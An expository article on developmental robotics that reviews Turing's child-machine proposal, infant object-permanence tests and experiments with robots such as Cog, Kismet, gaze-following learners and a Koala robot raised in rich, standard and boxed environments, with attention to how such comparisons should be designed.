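# Whether a machine's early environment shapes what it learns about the world and about people

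## What does it mean to raise a machine, and how can its effects be tested?

Developmental robotics is the study of robots, real or simulated, that acquire abilities over time through experience, in a process modeled on child development. Researchers build a learner with a body, some senses and a rule for learning, rather than programming in a finished skill. They then put it in an environment and observe what it comes to know and do. The machine's rearing environment is everything it can sense, touch and meet while it learns. Researchers need experiments to find out whether that environment changes the resulting machine, and most of the difficulty is in designing a comparison that could answer the question.

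The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed raising a machine before the field existed. He wanted to know how anyone could program a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers working at his speed might write such a mind directly in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded, so he looked for a quicker way. He observed that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. One could therefore program only a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because it would then need little programming.

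Turing proposed that an experimenter teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, since he did not expect the first to be good. He was unsure how much of a body a machine needed. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But he also suggested buying a machine the best sense organs available and naming things for it, as one does for a child. He thought people should try both this approach and abstract tasks such as chess.

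Developmental robotics gives the learning machine sense organs. *Developmental Robotics* (Lungarella and Gómez, 2009) contrasts this approach with programming a robot for one specific task. The engineer instead starts a developmental process and keeps it going while the robot interacts with its physical surroundings and with people or other robots. A network trained on a fixed dataset gets the same pictures whatever it does, usually in shuffled order, whereas a robot that turns its head changes what it sees next. The robot's experience also arrives in sequence, with each moment much like the last, and its body and surroundings may change while it learns. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that work on static datasets often omits these features, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated the field's mechanisms one at a time and over short periods.

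### How a network learns from error and from reward

Today's developmental robots usually learn with a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Learning means changing the weights.

Suppose the network receives a camera image of a rolling ball and has to predict the next image. The camera then supplies the true one. Write $\hat{x}$ for the predicted image and $x$ for the actual one. A common measure of prediction error is $L = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$, the squared difference summed over all the pixels. Each weight $w$ then moves a small step in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

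$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody has to label anything. After many repetitions the weights hold whatever regularities helped with the prediction, in this case perhaps that balls keep rolling.

Learning from reward concerns what to do rather than what to expect. The network assigns a probability to each available action, acts, and receives a number $r_t$ at each step $t$. Training raises the expected total

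$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. In practice an action that led to more reward than the learner's average in that situation becomes more probable, and an action that led to less becomes rarer. Turing had already described the principle, along with its weakness. If the teacher has no other channel, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Prediction error carries far more, since a camera image of 96 by 96 pixels supplies over nine thousand corrections at once.

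A learner can also have intrinsic motivation, which means it generates its own reward for surprise or novelty without an outside task. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated infant for discovering new contacts on its own skin and for following its moving hands with its gaze, and it learned to do both.

### What "a rich, staged environment" runs together

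People who recommend a rich, staged environment for a machine usually mean several things at once. Richness is the variety of objects, events and partners the learner encounters, not the amount of time it spends with them. Staging is a deliberate order, usually from simple to complex. Physical interaction means the learner's movements change what it senses next. Social exposure means contact with a caregiver, a person or program that feeds the learner, shows it things, corrects it or answers it.

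An experimenter can vary some of these separately. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that randomly chooses a room's size, its wall textures, and the number and colours of its toys, and can reproduce any room exactly. An experimenter could therefore raise one simulated infant in a single room and an identical infant in a thousand different rooms. Training can also be staged without changing the room, as when Baby Sophia's training went from one hand to both.

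*The dynamic lift of developmental process* (Smith and Breazeal, 2007) describes an experiment on physical interaction in human babies. Infants aged two to five months wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up objects by swiping at them. After two weeks, they explored objects with their eyes, hands and mouths more than other infants did, even with the mittens off. The control infants had no mitten sessions, so extra practice with toys may account for part of the gain.

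Social exposure is the hardest to isolate because a caregiver reacts to the learner. A tutor guides a clumsy pupil differently from a deft one, so two learners with the same tutor do not get the same experience. *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how this mutual adjustment shapes the interaction and, through it, a robot's motor learning. Simulators have only begun to include social exposure. López and colleagues list social partners among the extensions they still want, and *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) generates the touch and vision an infant would receive from a caregiver.

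The results of rearing a machine also need to be separated into concepts, behaviour and values. A concept is something the learner has grasped about how the world works, such as object permanence, which means treating an object as still there when nobody can sense it. Behaviour is what the learner does. Values are stable preferences that guide its choices in new situations, even when nobody rewards them. A robot might expect a covered toy to still be there but never reach for it. Another might hand toys to a person throughout training but stop when the rewards stop, which would mean the training had produced a behaviour but not a value.

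### Piaget's substages and the hidden-toy test

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made object permanence a prominent idea. He held that infants build their knowledge by acting on things. He called the first two years of life the sensorimotor stage and divided it into six substages.

| Age in months | What the infant does | What happens with a hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Uses reflexes: sucks, tracks with the eyes, closes the hand | Shows little awareness that it has gone |
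| 1–4 | Repeats actions centred on its own body | Looks for a few moments at the place where it was |
| 4–8 | Repeats actions that affect objects | Reaches for it if part of it still shows |
| 8–12 | Combines actions to reach a goal | Finds it, but may return to an old hiding place |
| 12–18 | Tries out new means | Follows several moves, if all are visible |
| 18–24 | Works out solutions in its head | Infers a move that took place out of sight |

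Roboticists have borrowed a test based on the "old hiding place" in the fourth row. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant watches, and the infant retrieves it. After repeating this several times, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. Infants under twelve months typically still reach for A. Piaget thought they did this because their memory of the object was still tied to the action that had retrieved it before.

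The main objection to using a list of substages and ages as a robot's syllabus is that experience, rather than age, may bring on each change. Smith and Breazeal describe how Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett found in 1984 that infants who had crawled more did better on the hidden-toy test. To test whether moving about caused the improvement, the researchers put babies in wheeled walkers, which let them move about early, and those babies passed months ahead of the usual age. This result is stronger evidence against fixed ages than against a fixed order. It also doesn't show that infants stay the same throughout infancy, and López and colleagues complain that most robots and simulators copy an infant of one particular age. Their own simulated infant has a body that grows from birth to 24 months and eyesight that sharpens over that time.

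### Violation of expectation

An infant who does not lift a cloth to find a hidden object may still know it is there, because searching takes coordination as well as knowledge. Psychologists therefore devised a test that requires only looking, called violation of expectation (VoE). They show an infant a possible event and a similar impossible one, and see which the infant looks at longer.

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the classic experiment, which Baillargeon and colleagues published in 1985. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, through the space the box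 occupied. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already bored with the full swing. The difference disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's path, so infants were not simply more attracted to the full swing. Baillargeon later repeated the result with infants of four and a half months, and with three-and-a-half-month-olds who lost interest quickly.

Another control tests whether infants look for an explanation. A tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a window but does not appear in the window. Infants look longer at this than when a short rabbit does the same. But if they have first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, the difference disappears, presumably because two rabbits make the event possible.

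The looking test and the search test give different ages for object permanence, sometimes with nearly the same scene. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* compares the results: infants of eight months look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two places, but infants of nine months still search the wrong place. Looking may reveal a concept that infants cannot yet use to guide their hands, or looking time may measure something simpler. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both at a plainly new object and at one that an experimenter had covertly switched, so looking time could not distinguish novelty from a broken expectation. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent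 occluded objects* measured pupil size and found evidence of object permanence at 18 months but not at 10. Paulus (2022) wants psychologists to abandon the violation-of-expectation method. Margoni and colleagues, one of whom invented the drawbridge experiment, defend it, but they too require researchers to rule out simpler explanations case by case.

Testing a machine resolves part of the dispute, because researchers can measure its prediction error directly instead of inferring surprise from gaze. They still need controls, because a machine trained in a bare room may predict everything badly in a new one. To account for this, they need to compare its error on the impossible event with its error on the matching possible one.

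### The logic of a fair test

What a machine ends up with depends on more than its upbringing. Schematically,

$$\text{outcome} = f(\text{design},\ \text{body},\ \text{reward},\ \text{experience},\ \text{chance})$$

where design covers the network, its learning rule and anything else the engineer built in. To find out what experience does, one has to hold design, body and reward fixed and vary experience alone. Turing's procedure ran the other way: he would have tried one child machine after another to see which learned best.

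Factors other than the environment can also have sizeable effects on learning. López and colleagues trained their simulated infant to touch a target with its right hand and altered only the delay before sensory signals arrived. It learned the task with delays of 0, 50 and 200 milliseconds, but longer delays slowed learning, and delay also made its movements noisier. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the reward, using three different formulas for curiosity. They raised simulated animals in chambers that each contained a single object, then let them choose between that object and a blank wall. Depending on the formula, the animals spent an average of 67, 59 or 50 per cent of the time by the object, where 50 per cent is chance. Comparing a rich room under one formula with a bare room under another would therefore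 not show whether the room or the formula caused any difference.

A network starts from random weights, so chance affects what it learns. Pak and colleagues raised 26 learners per formula in each rearing condition, identical except for their starting weights and what followed from them, and the learners still turned out markedly different from one another. Raising one robot per environment therefore gives only anecdotal evidence of the environment's effect. Pak and colleagues also froze the weights before testing, so that learning during the test could not be mistaken for an effect of the rearing.

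### A worked example with equal hours

Take a large group of identical simulated infants with the same body and reward, no caregiver, and 100 hours of experience each. Half grow up with fifty toys and half with two. Within each half, some get their sessions in order (toys in plain view, then partly covered, then fully hidden) and the others get exactly the same sessions in shuffled order. Afterwards every learner takes the hidden-toy test with frozen weights. These scores, the percentage of toys found, are invented:

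| | Ordered | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (fifty toys) | 80 | 70 |
| Poor (two toys) | 55 | 50 |

Comparing scores within a column isolates the effect of richness, which adds 25 points for the ordered learners and 20 for the shuffled ones. Comparing scores within a row isolates the effect of staging, which adds 10 points with fifty toys and 5 with two. This difference is an interaction, meaning that order helps more when there are more toys. An experimenter who had raised only the rich, ordered group and the poor, shuffled group would have found a 30-point gap but could not have determined how much of it came from richness and how much from staging.

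When total hours are fixed, a richer environment always means less repetition. A learner spends 50 hours on each of two toys, but only two hours on each of fifty. Timing could also skew the results. The ordered learners met fully hidden toys last, just before the test, and might do well only because the lesson was fresh. Giving all four groups the same final hour would remove most of that advantage.

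The test must also take place in the same room for everyone. If each learner were tested at home, the poor, ordered group might find 90 per cent of the toys in its bare room, where there are few places to look, while the rich, ordered group found 80 per cent in its cluttered one. The bare upbringing would seem better, even though the gap came only from the number of hiding places. A shared room can also favour one group if it resembles the room where that group grew up. It is safer to test every learner in two unfamiliar rooms, one bare and one cluttered, and to report the scores for each room separately.

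## What did the first robot infants learn from objects and from caregivers?

Laboratories in the 1990s usually had one robot each and did not raise robots in matched groups. Researchers wanted to find out whether a robot could learn anything from its surroundings at all. Their experiments are most useful as a record of what a single machine learned and how much its designers had to supply first.

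One of the best known of these machines was Cog, which Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993. Cog was based on the hypothesis that human-level intelligence requires experience of dealing with people, as infants have, and that a robot would need a lot of it over a long period. It had a humanlike body, with a head, a torso and two arms, so that people might treat it more as they treat one another. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also worked at MIT, thought Cog should have been a simulation, "because robotics research is really a software problem".

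### How Cog separated objects from the background

Some of Cog's most informative experiments were about objects rather than people. A camera image of a cube on a table does not show where the cube ends, because the edges of cube and table may line up, their colours may be similar, and a dark square on the cube's side could be a separate object lying on top. In *Early Integration of Vision and Manipulation*, Metta and Fitzpatrick (2002) had Cog find out where the cube ended by poking it. Cog had no sense of touch and only a simple flipper for each hand, but springs in its arm joints let it bump into things safely.

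The robot, Cog, first had to find its own arm. It swung the arm back and forth while a program measured movement in each part of the camera image. Whenever the arm reversed direction, the movement in some parts of the image reversed at the same instant, and those parts were the arm. After several reversals, other movement in the room was unlikely to match by coincidence. Metta and Fitzpatrick say that the method would work even if an engineer fitted a different-looking arm and stood nearby waving the old one. In about twenty minutes, Cog also built a table linking its joint angles to the arm's position in the image, so it no longer had to wave before each reach.

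Reaching required less learning because a linear formula converted the two angles of the robot's gaze into positions for six arm joints, and a short calibration determined the formula's coefficients.

Cog then reached towards a target and swept its flipper around it. When the flipper hit something movable, a new patch of the image began to move. The program classified whatever had been moving before the impact as arm or background, and the new patch as the object. In this way Cog picked out a yellow toy car on a yellow table, although the boundary between them was very faint.

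This method defines an object in practical terms as whatever moves together when something pushes it. The results are unclear for liquids and tangled heaps, which Metta and Fitzpatrick count in the method's favour because the idea of a single object is unclear there too. The designers programmed this definition into Cog, along with the arm movements and the test for a collision. Cog itself learned the outlines of the particular things on its table.

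Metta and Fitzpatrick compare Cog's progress from learning about its body to learning about objects with Piaget's early substages. The researchers chose the order of Cog's steps and wrote a program for each one.

### Learning which way things roll

Once Cog could isolate an object, it could find out how the object behaved. Fitzpatrick's thesis chapter *Rock and roll* describes an experiment he ran with Metta, in which Cog poked a toy car, a juice bottle, a ball and a cube about a hundred times each. Each time, Cog chose at random whether to pull the object in, push it away, tap it from the side, or slap it outwards after drawing its arm in to its torso.

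After each poke, the program identified the object by comparing its colours with those of earlier objects. This method was crude, and when a passing child got Cog to poke his baseball cap, the program grouped the cap with the ball. The program then found the object's long axis, followed the object for twelve video frames, and recorded the angle between the axis and the direction of travel. Over many pokes, the car tended to move along its axis and the bottle at right angles to its own. The ball and the cube had no preferred direction.

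Cog also recorded which way each kind of poke usually sent things. Write $\mu_a$ for the usual direction of movement after poke $a$, $\psi$ for the angle at which the object now lies, and $\alpha$ for its preferred rolling direction relative to its axis. To make a familiar object roll, Cog chose the poke that came closest to the direction in which the object rolls:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left|\mu_a - (\psi + \alpha)\right|$$

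A bottle lying across the robot's view rolls towards or away from the robot, so an outward slap would set it rolling. After a quarter turn, the robot would have to tap the bottle from the side.

In 100 trials with the car and the bottle, Cog made 15 mistakes. Clumsy arm control caused 12 of them, and the robot misjudged the object's orientation in the other 3. The experimenters judged success by watching and called the test qualitative. They didn't report how often random pokes would have made the same toys roll, so it isn't clear how many of the 85 successes depended on learning.

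A related experiment, in Fitzpatrick, Metta and colleagues' *Learning About Objects Through Action*, did include random trials. In about 70 pushes, Babybot, a robot at the University of Genoa, learned which way a toy moved when the robot's hand started from each of four positions. It then had to push the toy towards a second toy. In 54 trials with random starting positions, the errors were spread fairly evenly from no error to the exact opposite direction. When Babybot used what it had learned, most errors were close to zero. This is good evidence that experience improved the robot's behaviour, but it does not show whether different toys or a different kind of practice would have improved it more.

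Cog could also copy people. When someone poked the car, the robot stored the angle between the car's movement and its usual rolling direction. When the car appeared again, even if it faced another way, Cog chose the poke most likely to reproduce that angle. If the person had hit the car sideways, Cog did too, although it normally tried to make the car roll. Cog interpreted the person's action by its effect on a familiar toy, without any description of a human arm or hand. This small social ability therefore depended on its earlier play with objects.

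Cog learned how things roll from its environment. If the researchers had given it only cubes, it would have had no rolling direction to learn. But its designers supplied the inclination to make things roll, so the experiment produced a limited concept and some useful behaviour, and no new values.

### Kismet and the people who adjusted to it

Unlike Cog's toys, the people who played with Kismet responded to how well the robot was coping. Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head, at MIT in the late 1990s. In MIT News' *Team builds 'sociable' robot*, she said the goal was a machine that learns as people do, through social interactions.

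An infant learns little when nothing is happening or when too much happens at once. Breazeal and Scassellati (2000), in *Infant-like social interactions between a robot and a human caregiver*, present a mechanism for keeping interaction between these extremes. Their robot, Kismet, had drives, which are internal quantities that its program tried to keep within a set range. A drive works roughly like a thermostat, except that Kismet could not adjust the stimulation by itself. It needed a person to do that, and influenced them through its face and movements.

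If someone waved a toy too vigorously, Kismet's face took on an expression resembling fear or annoyance, which prompted the person to ease off. An expression of interest encouraged more play. When an object was too close for its cameras to see well, Kismet drew back. This helped the cameras a little, but Breazeal told MIT News that the larger benefit came from people backing away too, because they take the robot's withdrawal as a strong cue to do so. She called this "social amplification".

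By watching Kismet's face, a person could supply movement at roughly the pace the robot could process, without needing a lesson plan. But the person mostly adjusted intensity rather than difficulty, and Kismet's researchers concentrated on getting the interaction to work. Breazeal and Scassellati's *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* reports how perception, attention, motivation and movement worked together during play with a caregiver. The MIT AI Lab described the larger plan as building infant-like abilities and learning algorithms into a robot, then letting it acquire social skill through social experience.

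The first half of that plan took a lot of engineering. According to Discover's *Babybot*, an article about Kismet rather than the Genoa robot, Breazeal programmed Kismet's drives and gave it expressive features. These built-in parts also shaped Kismet's experience, since people probably treat a frowning robot differently from one with a blank face.

Breazeal's group later built a robot that did learn from face-to-face play. Smith and Breazeal describe how it tried out facial expressions while a person imitated them, as adults often do with babies. The robot could not see its own face but could sense the positions of its features. It started with a rough map of which regions of a human face matched its own, but no information about how the movements corresponded. A built-in measure picked out movements of the person's face that came soon after the robot's own. The robot learned the correspondence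 from these movements and could then imitate expressions that had not been part of the game. Even with the built-in map and timing measure, it needed a partner who had a similar face and was willing to copy it.

### Learning to follow a caregiver's gaze

A caregiver can help a robot even without adapting to it. Joint attention means looking at the same thing as someone else, and children rely on it to learn words because it helps them work out what the speaker is talking about. In *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?*, Nagai, Hosoda and Asada asked whether a robot could learn joint attention from a caregiver who never told it whether it was right.

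In each trial, the robot began by facing the caregiver, who was looking at one of several colourful objects. A built-in routine then turned the cameras to the most noticeable object in view. It gave each object $i$ the score

$$\alpha_1 f_i^{\text{col}} + \alpha_2 f_i^{\text{edg}} + \alpha_3 f_i^{\text{mot}}$$

where the three $f$ terms measure bright colour, complexity of texture and amount of motion, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each counts. In this experiment only colour counted. Once the chosen object was near the centre of the image, the robot treated the look as a success and trained a small neural network on it. The network received an image of the caregiver's face, 30 by 25 pixels, and the two angles of the camera head. It had to produce the head movement that had just brought the object into view.

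"Success" meant only that the robot was looking at some object. The robot had no information about whether the caregiver was looking at the same one, so many of its training examples were wrong. The method works because the wrong examples point in inconsistent directions. Suppose there are five objects, the caregiver is looking at one that lies 15 degrees to the left, and the robot picks an object at random. The four other objects could be anywhere, so over many trials their directions roughly cancel out. The average movement is then about a fifth of 15 degrees, or 3 degrees to the left, which is much too small but in the right direction. As the network gradually took over from the built-in routine during training, the robot ended up looking near the right object more often, and more of its training examples were correct.

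Nagai and colleagues tried the method with one, three, five and ten objects. With several objects, success began at chance (about one look in ten for ten objects) and rose to a high level over some 300,000 learning steps. They published the success rates as curves and gave no number for the final level.

They also compared the robot's progress with the stages that the psychologists Butterworth and Jarrett had described in infants:

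| Infant's age | What the infant does | Matching period in the robot's training (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Looks at something interesting, wherever the caregiver looks | 20,000–30,000 |
| 12 months | Follows the caregiver's gaze to objects already in view | 120,000–130,000 |
| 18 months | Turns to find objects that were out of view | 270,000–280,000 |

The robot's successful looks spread beyond its initial field of view without anyone programming that directly. The resemblance is still weaker evidence about infants than it seems, because the designers fixed in advance the schedule on which the network replaced the built-in routine. They had therefore partly programmed the move from the first stage to the second. Nagai and colleagues wanted future versions to time this change by the robot's own performance.

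The caregiver was also a set of 125 recordings. Each recording contained a real image of the caregiver's face and the head movement that led to the right object, and a computer added the other objects at random positions. At one look every five seconds, 300,000 looks of live training would have taken about 17 days without a break. Because the robot practised on the same recordings used to measure its success rates, the curves do not show how well it would have done with an unfamiliar face.

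The same group ran one of the period's few comparisons between two ways of teaching. In *A Developmental Approach Accelerates Learning of Joint Attention*, Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2002) gave a robot a caregiver who corrected its camera movements, roughly at first and more exactly as the robot's errors shrank. In the other condition, the robot had to find its own corrections, and it got one only when its cameras happened to land on the object. Errors fell faster with the caregiver's help.

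The caregiver made the answers gradually more exact, and also supplied answers that the unaided robot had to find by luck. A robot given exact answers from the start might have learned just as quickly. The experiment therefore supports the value of a teacher, but it cannot show whether teaching in stages helped.

### Why exaggerated movements help

The gaze-following robot worked from a still image of a face, but infants also see the head turn. *Robots that learn to establish joint visual attention* (Nagai, 2005) modelled how this movement helps a learner follow the gaze. Movement matters even more when an adult demonstrates an action. Someone who shows an infant how to stack cups inside one another also moves their head, sleeves and free hand, and the infant cannot yet tell which movements are part of the task.

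When adults demonstrate things to infants, they make larger movements, repeat them, and pause longer and more often (summarized in Ugur, Baraglia and colleagues, 2015, *Use of speech and motion cues for bootstrapping complex action learning*). Psychologists call this motionese, after "motherese", the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies.

Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, examined why motionese might help a learner who does not know what to watch. They analysed parents' demonstrations with a model of attention that used no knowledge of the task and selected whatever stood out, as Nagai's earlier robot had selected the most colourful object. Motionese drew the model's attention to important parts of the action, such as its goal, and to properties of the objects. Nagai and Rohlfing attributed these effects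 to parents holding back some body movements and adding others, and to the frequent social signals they gave their infants.

Pausing after an action could help a learner notice the result, even if the learner has no concept of a result. While a parent's hand is moving, it competes with the cup for attention. If the parent puts the cup down and then keeps still, the hand no longer stands out through its motion, and a brightly coloured cup in its final position may become the most noticeable thing in view.

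Nagai's group also suggested that people may exaggerate their demonstrations because they can see what a robot is looking at. If so, the gaze of a robot with very simple attention would lead people to teach more clearly, in a way the robot can follow. Kismet's expressions had similarly affected how strongly people stimulated it.

The 2009 analysis measured what stood out to a model, not whether a robot learns an action sooner from motionese. To test that, researchers would have to train identical robots on exaggerated and ordinary demonstrations of the same action, and define what counts as exaggerated. Rohlfing et al. (2022) note that researchers have described the changes adults make in their speech well, but the changes in their actions less exactly.

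### The end of Cog and what the field kept

Development of Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. It isn't clear why the project ended, but it did not show that the hypothesis was wrong. The hypothesis called for a long period of human company, which Cog never had, and the experiments with objects used a few hundred pokes.

Metta and Fitzpatrick called their result an "existence proof", and the term fits most of this early work. One robot in one setting is enough to show that a machine can learn from poking things or watching a face. Researchers then seldom raised a second robot differently for comparison.

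Researchers continued to use Metta and Fitzpatrick's sequence after Cog. Natale, Orabona and colleagues (2007) described a robot that would first push, pull and grasp objects to learn about them, then use what it learned to interpret events around it. Metta also worked on iCub, a child-like humanoid for general research. In *Introduction to the iCub Robot*, he said the idea was to make the robot "as complicated as possible" so that researchers could do whatever they liked with it, and he admitted that it often breaks. By 2015, Ugur and colleagues were teaching an iCub with speech and motion cues inspired by parents.

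Other researchers moved to simulation, as Minsky had recommended. A simulated infant never breaks, and copying it costs almost nothing.

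## Does a robot raised in a richer environment learn more?

At the University of Hertfordshire, Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development*, raised robots of the same kind for an hour each in a standard room, a room with more things in it, or a cardboard box. The robot from the fuller room did best on every test, and the one from the box showed almost no sign of learning. The experiment's design leaves several explanations open, though, and understanding them requires knowing how the robot worked.

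### Needs, hormones and a network that grows

The robot was a Koala II, a wheeled machine with 14 infrared sensors, a microphone and a webcam with simple colour vision. Its program had to keep its energy, health and internal temperature within limits. Energy drained as the robot ran, and a full charge lasted about five minutes. Health fell when the robot hit something hard. Temperature rose with speed, and the robot could cool down only by slowing or stopping. It regained energy or health by standing within about 10 centimetres of the right resource, a small plastic ball. If energy or health reached zero, or temperature reached 100, the robot counted as dead.

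The robot's network could not read these quantities directly. For each of them, the program released an artificial hormone, which is a number that decays over time and changes how strongly parts of the network respond. The amount released was

$$\text{secretion}_h = \psi_h \times \text{deficit}_h$$

where $\psi_h$ is a constant for hormone $h$ and the deficit is how far the quantity had moved from its ideal level. The robot's sensitivity to each hormone also shifted with past exposure, so a robot could get used to running low. In the standard room it at first went looking for a resource whenever a level fell below about 90 per cent, and later waited until about 60.

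Two more hormones, curiosity and stress, affected how the robot treated unfamiliar things. Curiosity rose when things were going well. Stress rose with unmet needs, bad experiences and the amount of stimulation, and it suppressed curiosity.

The network had three fixed input nodes, for vision, infrared and sound, and behind them a layer that started empty. This layer gained a node whenever an unfamiliar pattern arrived or two or more of its existing nodes fired together. The connection between two nodes grew stronger the more often they fired together, and disappeared if it became very weak. New nodes also recorded how the robot's energy, health and temperature were changing at the time. If energy rose while a certain ball was in front of the robot, the nodes for that ball came to predict energy, and a robot low on energy would steer towards the ball.

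The strength of these connections also showed how novel an object was, since a connection became strong only after the object had behaved as expected many times. The curiosity hormone amplified weak connections, which drew the robot towards unfamiliar objects, while stress amplified strong ones and sent it back to familiar objects, often a wall.

### Three upbringings

Each robot spent its first ten minutes with a caregiver, who brought it resources and so taught it what restored energy and health. The caregiver then left, and the robots spent the remaining 50 minutes in different places.

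The standard environment was the open laboratory, with resources near the corners. For the first half hour, the robot spent 93 per cent of its time searching for them. It then began to follow the walls, and later to use landmarks such as a blue screen, which reduced searching to 21 per cent of its time. The robot had little to do in the time this freed, because most objects in the room were too heavy to move. It pushed the plastic balls around for a while and was often idle.

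The rich environment was the same room with added structures built from light tin cans and two small robots that moved at random. Once the robot had moved away, the caregiver rebuilt anything it had knocked over. For about half an hour this robot developed almost exactly as the standard one did, because finding resources took up most of its time. It then started following and pushing the small robots, which stopped when touched and soon lost their novelty, while the cans stayed novel for longer. When the robot first bumped into a structure, cans fell on and around it, its stress hormone rose, and it retreated. It later returned when its curiosity was high, and tried circling the structures, stopping at different distances and pushing with different force.

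Around the 54th minute, the robot gently pushed over a structure, moved away and stopped. When the caregiver came to rebuild it, the robot went straight to them. It repeated this sequence 11 more times in the last six minutes. Lones and colleagues think the robot had probably learned to bring the caregiver back, as the caregiver was highly novel to it. They point out that the sequence occurred only when curiosity was high and stress was low, and that nodes associated with the caregiver were active while the robot dealt with the cans. The robot's moving away also fits this reading, since the caregiver came in only after the robot had left.

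But the caregiver came after every collapse, so a robot drawn only to falling cans would also have had many visits. The experimenters could have tested for this by having the caregiver stop coming. The robot should then have gradually stopped pushing cans if it had been doing so to bring the caregiver, but carried on if it was drawn to the cans themselves. Either way, the designers had built in the attraction to novelty, so the robot learned at most a new behaviour that satisfied it, not a new value.

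The third robot spent its 50 minutes alone in a small cardboard box with the resources directly in front of it. It stayed mostly inactive.

### How the three robots did on the tests

The experimenters first tested whether each robot could learn about a better energy source, a white AIBO robot dog that recharged the Koala four times as fast as the usual resource. They kept the Koala's energy at 20 per cent so that it always needed charging, and suppressed its curiosity hormone so that it would not pick the AIBO just for being new. In each of ten rounds, the robot spent ten seconds beside the AIBO and then chose between it and the old resource, both about a metre away. The experimenters then ran ten more rounds with a black AIBO, without putting it beside the robot first.

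They also adapted two of the infant tests. In their hidden-toy test, the robot set off towards a resource it needed, two metres away, and the experimenters hid the resource behind five tin cans. In the violation-of-expectation test, they placed a white ball in front of the robot and measured how long the robot attended to it. For the impossible version, they altered the robot's sensor readings so that the ball seemed to shrink as the robot approached. Each robot had ten trials of each kind.

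| Test | Standard room | Rich room | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better energy source | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chose a similar source it had not tried | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Found the hidden resource | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average attention to the impossible ball | 18.0 s | 50.0 s | 18.6 s |
| Average attention to the possible ball | 15.9 s | 16.5 s | 18.7 s |

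The two energy tests are not fully independent. The boxed robot never chose the white AIBO, so it had no preference to carry over to the black one. The standard robot chose the white AIBO seven times but valued it only slightly more than the old resource, so it had little preference to carry over. The second test was therefore a real test of transfer only for the rich-room robot, which passed it every time.

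The hidden-resource test has a more serious problem, because only the rich-room robot had grown up with the kind of cans it used. The standard robot suddenly had five unfamiliar objects in its path. The rich-room robot might also have driven towards the cans because they attracted it, and found the resource behind them by chance. But in all ten trials, the part of its network associated with the resource stayed active after the cans hid the resource, including the three trials it failed, when it drove past the hiding place. Trials with cans and nothing behind them would show how much of its success came from the cans.

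The shrinking ball produced the most striking difference between the robots. The rich-room robot attended to it three times as long as to the ordinary ball. It attended to the ordinary ball about as long as the other robots did, so it was not simply more attentive to everything. It is less clear what it had learned that the standard robot had not. The standard robot had also spent most of an hour driving up to plastic balls, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn that things look bigger up close. Perhaps the two robots had similar expectations, but the rich-room robot reacted more strongly when something violated them.

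Lones and colleagues accept that novelty might explain the longer attention, but they distinguish two kinds. A new object creates new nodes. A familiar-looking object that behaves unexpectedly activates an existing pathway and adds many new nodes along it, and the overlapping connections feed activity back into the pathway. They expect this reaction to fade once the robot has seen the event often enough. It did not fade within ten trials; the rich-room robot's attention averaged 48 seconds over the first five and 52 over the last five.

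### Ten trials on one robot are not ten robots

*From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development* concludes that richer early experience correlates with greater cognitive ability. The correlation is based on only one robot per environment. The robots started with empty networks instead of random ones, but chance still affected what each one bumped into, what its noisy sensors picked up, and when. Pak and colleagues raised simulated animals in groups under identical conditions, and the animals still turned out markedly different from one another.

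Extra trials do not solve this. Suppose that robots from the same environment differ from one another with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and that one robot's results vary from trial to trial with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With $n$ robots per environment and $m$ trials for each, the variance of the environment's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Running more trials on the same robots reduces the error from trial-to-trial variation, but not the error from differences between robots. As an invented example, suppose the success rates of robots raised in the same environment have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a single pass-or-fail trial has a standard deviation of 50. Two hundred trials on one robot would then estimate the average success rate with a standard error of about 15 points, while spreading those trials evenly over 20 robots would reduce it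 to about 5.

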